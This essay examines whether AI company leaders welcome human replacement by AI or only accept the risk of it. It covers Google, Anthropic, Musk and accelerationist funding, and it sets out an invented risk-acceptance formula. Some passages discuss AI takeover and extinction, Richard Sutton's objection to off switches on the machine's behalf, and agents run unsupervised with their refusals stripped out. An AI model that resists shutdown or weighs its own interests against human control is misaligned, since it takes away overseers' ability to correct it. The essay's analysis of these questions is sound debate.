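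The way Google divided its computing power is slightly better evidence. In the 2017 email about processors, which OpenAI has published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a research group that worked closely with Google's product teams, had about 100,000 of them. DeepMind had to rent 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, and heavy use at Brain reduced everyone's quotas at DeepMind. This was a rival's guess, and Brain also did plenty of research with no immediate product. But if Page had wanted above all to bring about the next stage of cosmic evolution, one might have expected him to give priority for processors to the lab trying hardest to do it.

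Google was also slow to give the public its most striking AI. Its researchers published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and the company demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. It released no public chatbot until 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular enough to threaten Google's search business. Page had left his job by then, though he still shared voting control with Brin. A company acting on his reported views would have moved faster, whereas Google did roughly what an ordinary company with a very profitable search engine and a reputation to protect would do.

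One Google decision fits a fear that Tegmark attributes to Page, that the military would take over AI. In 2018 Google said it would not renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI weapons. But thousands of employees had protested against the contract, and Sundar Pichai was running Google by then. If Page's convictions played any part, the relevant one was his dislike of military control, which many people who want humanity to last forever share.

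If Google had acted on the view, it might have given an AI system rights or resources that the company could not take back, or refused on principle to build a way of switching the system off. Nobody has reported anything of the kind. A subtler influence, such as a smaller budget for safety research or a warning that Page chose not to pursue, would be hard to detect from outside the company. Page may therefore still hold the view, but critics have no reported decision to attribute to it.

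In 2017, when Google seemed far ahead, Tegmark wrote that if superintelligent digital life takes over the universe in his lifetime, he would guess that Page's decisions were the cause. Since then, the two companies that began as reactions against a larger rival have done at least as much as Google to set the pace of AI development.

### Anthropic and the careful competitor

Anthropic's founders had spent years among effective altruists, who thought that AI could greatly improve human life or wipe out humanity. By 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei, who worked on OpenAI's GPT models, had concluded that Sam Altman was putting speed ahead of safety. They left with about 15 colleagues and founded Anthropic, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026). Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that they left because they no longer trusted Altman. Musk was in litigation with Altman at the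 time, so he had an interest in believing this, but his account agrees with the others.

Anthropic's strategy follows from its fears. The company reasons that somebody will build very powerful AI, and that only people with access to the most powerful models can find out how those models go wrong, because even careful study of weaker ones reveals little about them. It concludes that a careful company should be among the leaders, and that staying there requires selling products, raising money and releasing new models about as fast as everyone else. Anthropic followed this reasoning far enough to drop its pledge to pause, as well as to delay some of its models.

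The commercial explanation is that skilled people in a booming industry often leave to start their own company, and these founders became extremely rich. A reputation for caution also helps attract researchers, as well as corporate customers who worry about embarrassing mistakes. Accelerationists add, much as Ng does, that safety rules would burden the company's smaller competitors. That argument is weakened by the fact that OpenAI could afford to comply too. If strict rules simply benefited the biggest labs, OpenAI's backers would have less reason to spend so much money opposing them.

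Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by profit. The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for mass surveillance and for weapons that fire without a human's approval, Vox reports. Amodei, who had long opposed both uses, refused. In early 2026 the Trump administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist that forbids other government contractors to do business with it, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. Amodei had stated his conviction beforehand, the refusal foreseeably cost the company business, and a rival took the contract without the same objections, so the answers to most of the test's questions suggest conviction. Publicity is a less likely motive, because few companies would choose to advertise by getting blacklisted.

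It is much less clear that these convictions made the world safer, as the founders intended. OpenAI's willingness to take the Pentagon's work suggests that one company's refusal may change little. The founders' main bet, that adding a more careful company would reduce the danger, was also risky from the start. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if an existing company wins the AI race and 30% if a more careful newcomer wins. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of winning, it lowers the overall risk only if its arrival raises the others' chance of disaster by less than 10 percentage points. If it has a one in five chance, the limit is 5 points. These figures are invented, but founders may overestimate their own caution and underestimate how much they will speed up everyone else.

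Anthropic's founders would answer that this calculation leaves out the good a careful company can do even if it doesn't win. It can publish research on how models misbehave, which rivals can use. Anthropic also helped write AI safety laws in New York and California, and in early 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports regulation. These benefits are real, though a nonprofit or a university could provide some of them without training frontier models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shares the founders' fear of extinction, believes Anthropic will probably get everyone killed.

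Altman had made much the same argument in 2015, when he thought that somebody was going to build AI and that it should not be Google. Five years later, the Amodeis thought the same about OpenAI. The founders' reasoning made sense from their own positions, but each new company gave the next worried person another dangerous competitor.

Anthropic's founding is the clearest example of a leader's beliefs changing the industry, and the belief behind it was that human extinction would be a catastrophe. If the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, it might have become somewhat more careful, or Altman might have outvoted them, and there would probably be one fewer frontier company.

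### Musk's second thoughts

Musk now suspects that he started this pattern. In the July interview he said that he had backed OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He thought that its founding, and then Anthropic's split from it, had sped up the race he wanted to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes him as saying that it "just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could be sad about it or "join the club".

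He has a stake here too, because owning an AI company gives him reason to believe that nobody can stop AI. But the remark also counts against him, since he has always claimed the credit for founding OpenAI. The history of chatbots partly supports him, because Google kept its own from the public until ChatGPT forced it to respond. Nobody knows how much sooner that brought powerful AI, because Google already had the researchers and the computers, and some other start-up might have released a popular chatbot a year or two later.

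Musk's founding of xAI makes it difficult to say how much weight his convictions deserve. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (CursDeGuvernare, *Elon Musk, interviu*). According to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI the same month. At his trial against OpenAI, he said that the path to safety was for developers to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". When OpenAI's side asked why xAI was not a charity, he replied that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial. Before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked that it was "ironic" for someone so worried about extinction to create a company in the same field.

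Musk may have sincerely thought that a pause was best and that he had to compete if nobody would agree to one, which is also Altman's and Amodei's argument. Or he may mainly have wanted to catch up after ChatGPT's success, in which case a six-month pause for the leaders would have suited him well. Either motive would have led him to start xAI in 2023. Neither involves a hope that machines would replace people, and he had not yet written the posts that make his critics suspect him of that hope. By July 2026 his view of stopping had changed. He told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because he considered abundance for everyone the most likely outcome.

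### Accelerationist money

Critics looking for a successionist belief backed by money have their best chance with the accelerationists. Part of the movement holds views close to successionism. According to Vox, one of its manifestos plays down the danger that superintelligent AI will drive us extinct, on the grounds that higher intelligence would never have emerged if our ancestors had been "scared of evolutionary forks" from their own species. That argument shows that we benefited from those forks, but not that our ancestors did, and most of the species in our evolutionary tree are extinct.

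Marc Andreessen is the accelerationist with the most money to spend on these ideas. In his 2023 manifesto, he called for faster AI development to save lives. In 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped launch Leading the Future with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Vox, accelerationists had put $100 million into it by March 2026, five times what Anthropic gave to the other side. It supports candidates who want a federal law to override state AI laws with lighter national standards.

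This satisfies the first three questions fairly well, since Andreessen stated his belief beforehand, acted on it and paid for it. The commercial explanation is at least as good, though. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and those companies would save money under one mild set of rules instead of as many as fifty. Vox's writer complains that accelerationists rarely acknowledge how closely their principles match their financial interests. Banks and carmakers have also lobbied for federal rules that override stricter state ones, and people generally assume their motives were commercial.

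The money would probably have gone into politics in some form even if Andreessen had never written a manifesto, but his beliefs may explain the scale and tone of the effort. Not every investor with shares in AI companies helps launch a super PAC, and someone who thinks delaying AI is a kind of murder will fight regulation harder than someone who only objects to its cost. Conviction can make a person do more of what is already profitable and feel better about doing it.

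Andreessen hopes for a much larger human population, so his views also don't support the charge that AI developers welcome human replacement. Vox describes mainstream accelerationism as extreme optimism about what AI will do for society and a libertarian dislike of regulation. If its followers are wrong about the dangers, their political spending could help to kill everyone, including themselves, but the cause would be a mistaken forecast rather than a wish to see humans replaced.

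Since both successionists and optimists would pay to remove state AI laws, this spending doesn't show which of the two an investor is. A better test would be a rule that costs AI companies almost nothing and serves only to keep humans in charge. Legislators could, for example, forbid AI systems to own companies or vote on their boards. Investors who cared about profit or wanted AI to cure diseases would have little reason to fight such a rule today. An investor who spent millions to defeat it, arguing that it was unfair to the machines, would give critics the evidence they have so far not found.

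## Whether welcoming replacement differs in practice from accepting the risk

Anthropic's founders thought human extinction would be a catastrophe, and they train frontier models anyway. Someone who hoped for machine successors might have made many of the same decisions. If developers who dread replacement always acted the same way as those who welcome it, critics would gain little from learning which view a developer holds.

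### Dreading extinction and building anyway

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced his reasons, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but raced because they believed that "no one else will act responsibly". He called entering that race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

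Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the pressure to make people cut corners. He also thought colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped them justify pushing ahead. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so those shares don't explain much of his criticism.

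Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but he stayed at Anthropic. International Business Times also reports his caveat that current models pose no such threat.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep developing AI for money and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise get there first. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", which was why he had signed the employees' open letter that summer. He does safety research because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

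The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interprets the resignation and Hubinger's reply as two responses to one argument. Everyone involved seems to think the danger is real, and nobody thinks they can stop alone, because whoever worries least would take the lead. Hubinger decided this was a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic, but Coxon did not.

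Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to doubts that the dread is sincere by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Hubinger's figure is therefore not limited to people with a commercial interest.

Executives' estimates of the risk are less clear. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. When a television interviewer asked him in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject. He came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", as Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, complains in So8res (2026), *Anthropic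 is not living up to its ideals*.

### Newport's reply

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the Anthropic employees' rhetoric "brazen, anti-humanist, and, quite frankly, deranged". He argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents. Companies, he says, give these agents hacking tools, remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, and let them run unsupervised for days with few limits on what they can do. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing them with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue" because most customers have no use for them.

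If that is true, profit can't explain why they continue. Newport guesses that they believe in technological salvation, and that many of them expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it. He concludes that the companies are "acting outside market interest" and probably from an anti-human ideology. His argument directly challenges the sceptics, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting humanity gone.

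His estimate of the cost may be too low, though. Agents that work for long periods without supervision are also useful for AI research, and Anthropic says that Claude now "leads" about a quarter of the company's own AI research. A company that gave up such agents would probably improve its models more slowly and eventually lose customers, even if today's customers noticed no difference. One of Newport's readers suggested a more ordinary explanation, that software companies have always released products first and fixed them later.

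The word "anti-humanist" doesn't fit what the employees said, since they described extinction as the outcome to prevent. Newport also claims that they declared no interest in stopping, but neither of them said that, and he leaves out the part of Marks's post about wanting to slow down.

Newport has a better complaint about what the developers do. A person who thinks that his work may well kill everyone, and continues, is risking billions of other people's lives. Newport doubts that these agents can become superintelligent on their own, but developers who think they can are still wrong to take that risk, even if he is right.

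### A reckoning with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic can help to separate the attitudes. Suppose that a developer weighs what he gains by building against the harm he expects to add. He builds if

p × (1 − w) × (1 − r) × L < B

- p is the chance that his AI causes human extinction.
- L is how bad he would consider extinction if nothing made up for it.
- w is the share of that loss that he thinks AI successors would make good.
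- r is the chance that a rival would cause the same outcome if he held back.
- B is what he gains by building.

Let B be 1 and L be 20, so that he considers extinction twenty times as bad as building is good. These numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. A developer who sees no value in successors has a w of 0. Let a successionist have a w of 0.8. The highest risk that each would accept is:

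| Chance that a rival would do the same (r) | Sees no value in successors (w = 0) | Successionist (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | Any risk |

With no rivals, welcoming succession raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 5% to 25%. But a developer who dreads extinction and is 90% sure that a rival would cause it anyway will accept a 50% risk. The belief that someone else would do the same thing (replaceability) can therefore raise the acceptable risk as much as a belief in worthy successors, or more. For a developer with both beliefs, the formula gives a limit of 250%, so they would accept any risk.

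If the risk is Hubinger's 10%, both developers build when r is 0.9, so their actions don't show which of them would regret human extinction. If rivals agree to slow down and r falls below 0.5, the developer who dreads extinction stops, but the successionist keeps building even when r is 0, because he values the expected loss at only 0.4.

A difference in values sometimes shows more clearly during a race than when rivals slow down. At a risk of 60%, the developer who dreads extinction refuses to build even when r is 0.9, while the successionist builds. With no rivals, both refuse. But people at AI companies who publish a risk estimate usually put it closer to 10% or 25%. At those levels, the two developers can act the same during a race and differently once it ends.

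The value of w also depends on the kind of successor someone expects. A person who would welcome only conscious machines, and thinks half of disasters would produce them, has a w of 0.5 and accepts a 10% risk when there are no rivals. Someone who doesn't mind extinction has a w of 1 and accepts any risk. Someone who thinks the successors would be better than us has a w above 1 and counts extinction as a gain.

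In Newport's explanation, a developer who expects superintelligence to heal the world might set B at 10 instead of 1, and would then accept a 50% risk even with no rivals and no fondness for machines. An agreement to slow down would not change this developer's mind, though it would change Hubinger's if Hubinger is reasoning roughly according to the formula.

### Limits of the reckoning

Developers create r by their own choices. If three companies each justify setting r at 0.9 by the other two's decisions to continue, each will accept a 50% risk, although none would accept more than 5% if the others stopped. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that by dropping promises people had relied on, Anthropic made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another and coordinate. If he is right, Anthropic added to the competitive pressure it cited as its reason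 for dropping them.

A defender can answer that some rivals would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so in their case r is a fact about the world. But nobody can measure r, and developers have an obvious interest in estimating it high. In his remark about paranoia, Coxon in effect said that his colleagues had done so.

The formula also assumes that a rival's AI is exactly as dangerous as the developer's own, which Anthropic would dispute. Suppose that Anthropic's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a rival's has 15%, and that a rival is 90% likely to build one if Anthropic doesn't. Building then lowers the risk from 13.5% to 10%, so Anthropic would keep building however large L was. If its rivals verifiably stopped, though, building would raise the risk from zero to 10%, and a company that dreaded extinction would stop too. This version makes Anthropic's position much more reasonable,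 if it really is more careful than its rivals.

Another simplification is that the developer only chooses whether to build. He also chooses how carefully to build, and replaceability is a much weaker excuse for carelessness. If only the winner's AI matters, as in the race model, his own precautions determine what happens when he wins. Lowering p by one percentage point is worth 0.2 to the developer who dreads extinction and 0.04 to the successionist, whatever their rivals would have done. So the two should differ in how much they spend on safety even while both are racing.

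B includes both the good a developer hopes to do and the money it hopes to make. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it promised to pause if necessary, and at $380 billion when it withdrew the promise. The article doesn't claim that one caused the other. But a larger B raises the acceptable risk even if a developer's beliefs about humanity stay the same.

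The formula leaves out conscience. A company can replace one pretraining researcher fairly easily, so r is close to 1 for an individual employee, and by the formula almost everyone should stay. Coxon's first thought was "I can't be part of this anymore". Many people reason this way about killing. A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that his client would have found somebody else. Coxon decided only later that resigning in public might also do some good.

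### Signs that would tell the two attitudes apart

Developers who welcome replacement and those who only accept the risk can act alike if they expect rivals to build the technology anyway. The best evidence of a difference is therefore how they respond to proposals that would stop everyone, such as a law that inspectors could enforce against every developer. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A developer who dreads extinction and builds only because his rivals do should want some law of this kind, whereas a committed successionist would oppose even one that worked perfectly.

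Opposition to a particular bill is much weaker evidence that someone welcomes human replacement. Marc Andreessen opposes delay because he thinks it costs lives, and other people fear what a government would do with a monopoly on advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Someone who believes this might resist a long pause because he wants humanity to survive. It would be more informative to ask an opponent which bill he would accept, and whether any evidence of danger would persuade him to support a pause.

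The text of a company's proposals is good evidence here. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override much state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including holding back Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

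Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were costly, but not all of them bear on this question. Refusing Chinese customers is a sign of enmity, and a successionist who preferred American machines could refuse them too. Regulators' power to block training matters more, and Amodei asked for it in his November essay. If Anthropic's next draft grants that power in a form regulators could use against Anthropic, critics will have much less reason to doubt him.

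A second sign is how a developer acts when a rival stops. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days that September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's values, since the pause was short and Anthropic had presumably finished the model already. Anthropic's own delay, planned to last until January, gives OpenAI, Google and xAI a better opportunity to respond. A developer who has always blamed competition should slow down when competitors do. One who speeds up may be a successionist or may just want the lead, so speeding up is weaker evidence of successionism than slowing down is against it.

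A chief executive could also promise that his company will stop training larger models as soon as named rivals do so and inspectors confirm it. The promise would not require him to stop unless they did, so he couldn't refuse it on the ground that stopping alone is useless. If he objects that inspectors would miss cheating, he should be willing to pay for better inspection. Anthropic has promised that in certain circumstances it will wait until it matches its competitors' safety measures, but that is not a promise to stop if they stop.

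Soares asks for something like this when he argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence has a greater duty to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build something that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that you could do it more safely than your competitors. But developers who use the race as an excuse undermine it if they make no serious effort to end the race, however they feel about AI replacing humans.

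A developer's opposition to a cheap safeguard is revealing because the developer can't plausibly blame the cost. US Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu have introduced a bill that would require developers of powerful models to build in "kill switches". An engineer might object that such a switch wouldn't work against a system that could copy itself elsewhere. Richard Sutton objects to off switches on the machine's behalf, comparing them to a button that lets a parent turn off his child. A company that fought the bill for Sutton's reason would show that it gave the machine's interests some weight against ours, though a person can care about the welfare of AIs and still want humans to survive.

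Finally, outsiders could watch how developers respond to evidence about machine minds. If researchers found good reason to think that some AIs were conscious and happy, w would rise for a successionist who thinks like Martin Rees or Dan Faggella, but not for a developer who sees no value in successors. The successionist might not announce this, but their company's published risk reports could show whether it had begun to tolerate a higher chance of losing control, and what reason it gave.
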